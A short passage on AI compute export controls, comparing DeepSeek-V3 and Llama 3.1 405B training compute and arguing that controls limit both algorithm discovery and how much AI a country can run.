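Controls on compute hurt restricted developers more if the best algorithms need large scale. Josephson expects controls to slow the discovery and testing of these algorithms, while improvements that work at any scale continue. DeepSeek still made substantial progress under restrictions, training DeepSeek-V3 with a final run of 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at large scale, so deeper cuts in compute might have made them less useful.

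Even where model quality has a ceiling, export controls can limit how much AI a country can run. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could have an equally good model for finding software flaws and still need ten times as long to check its own code.
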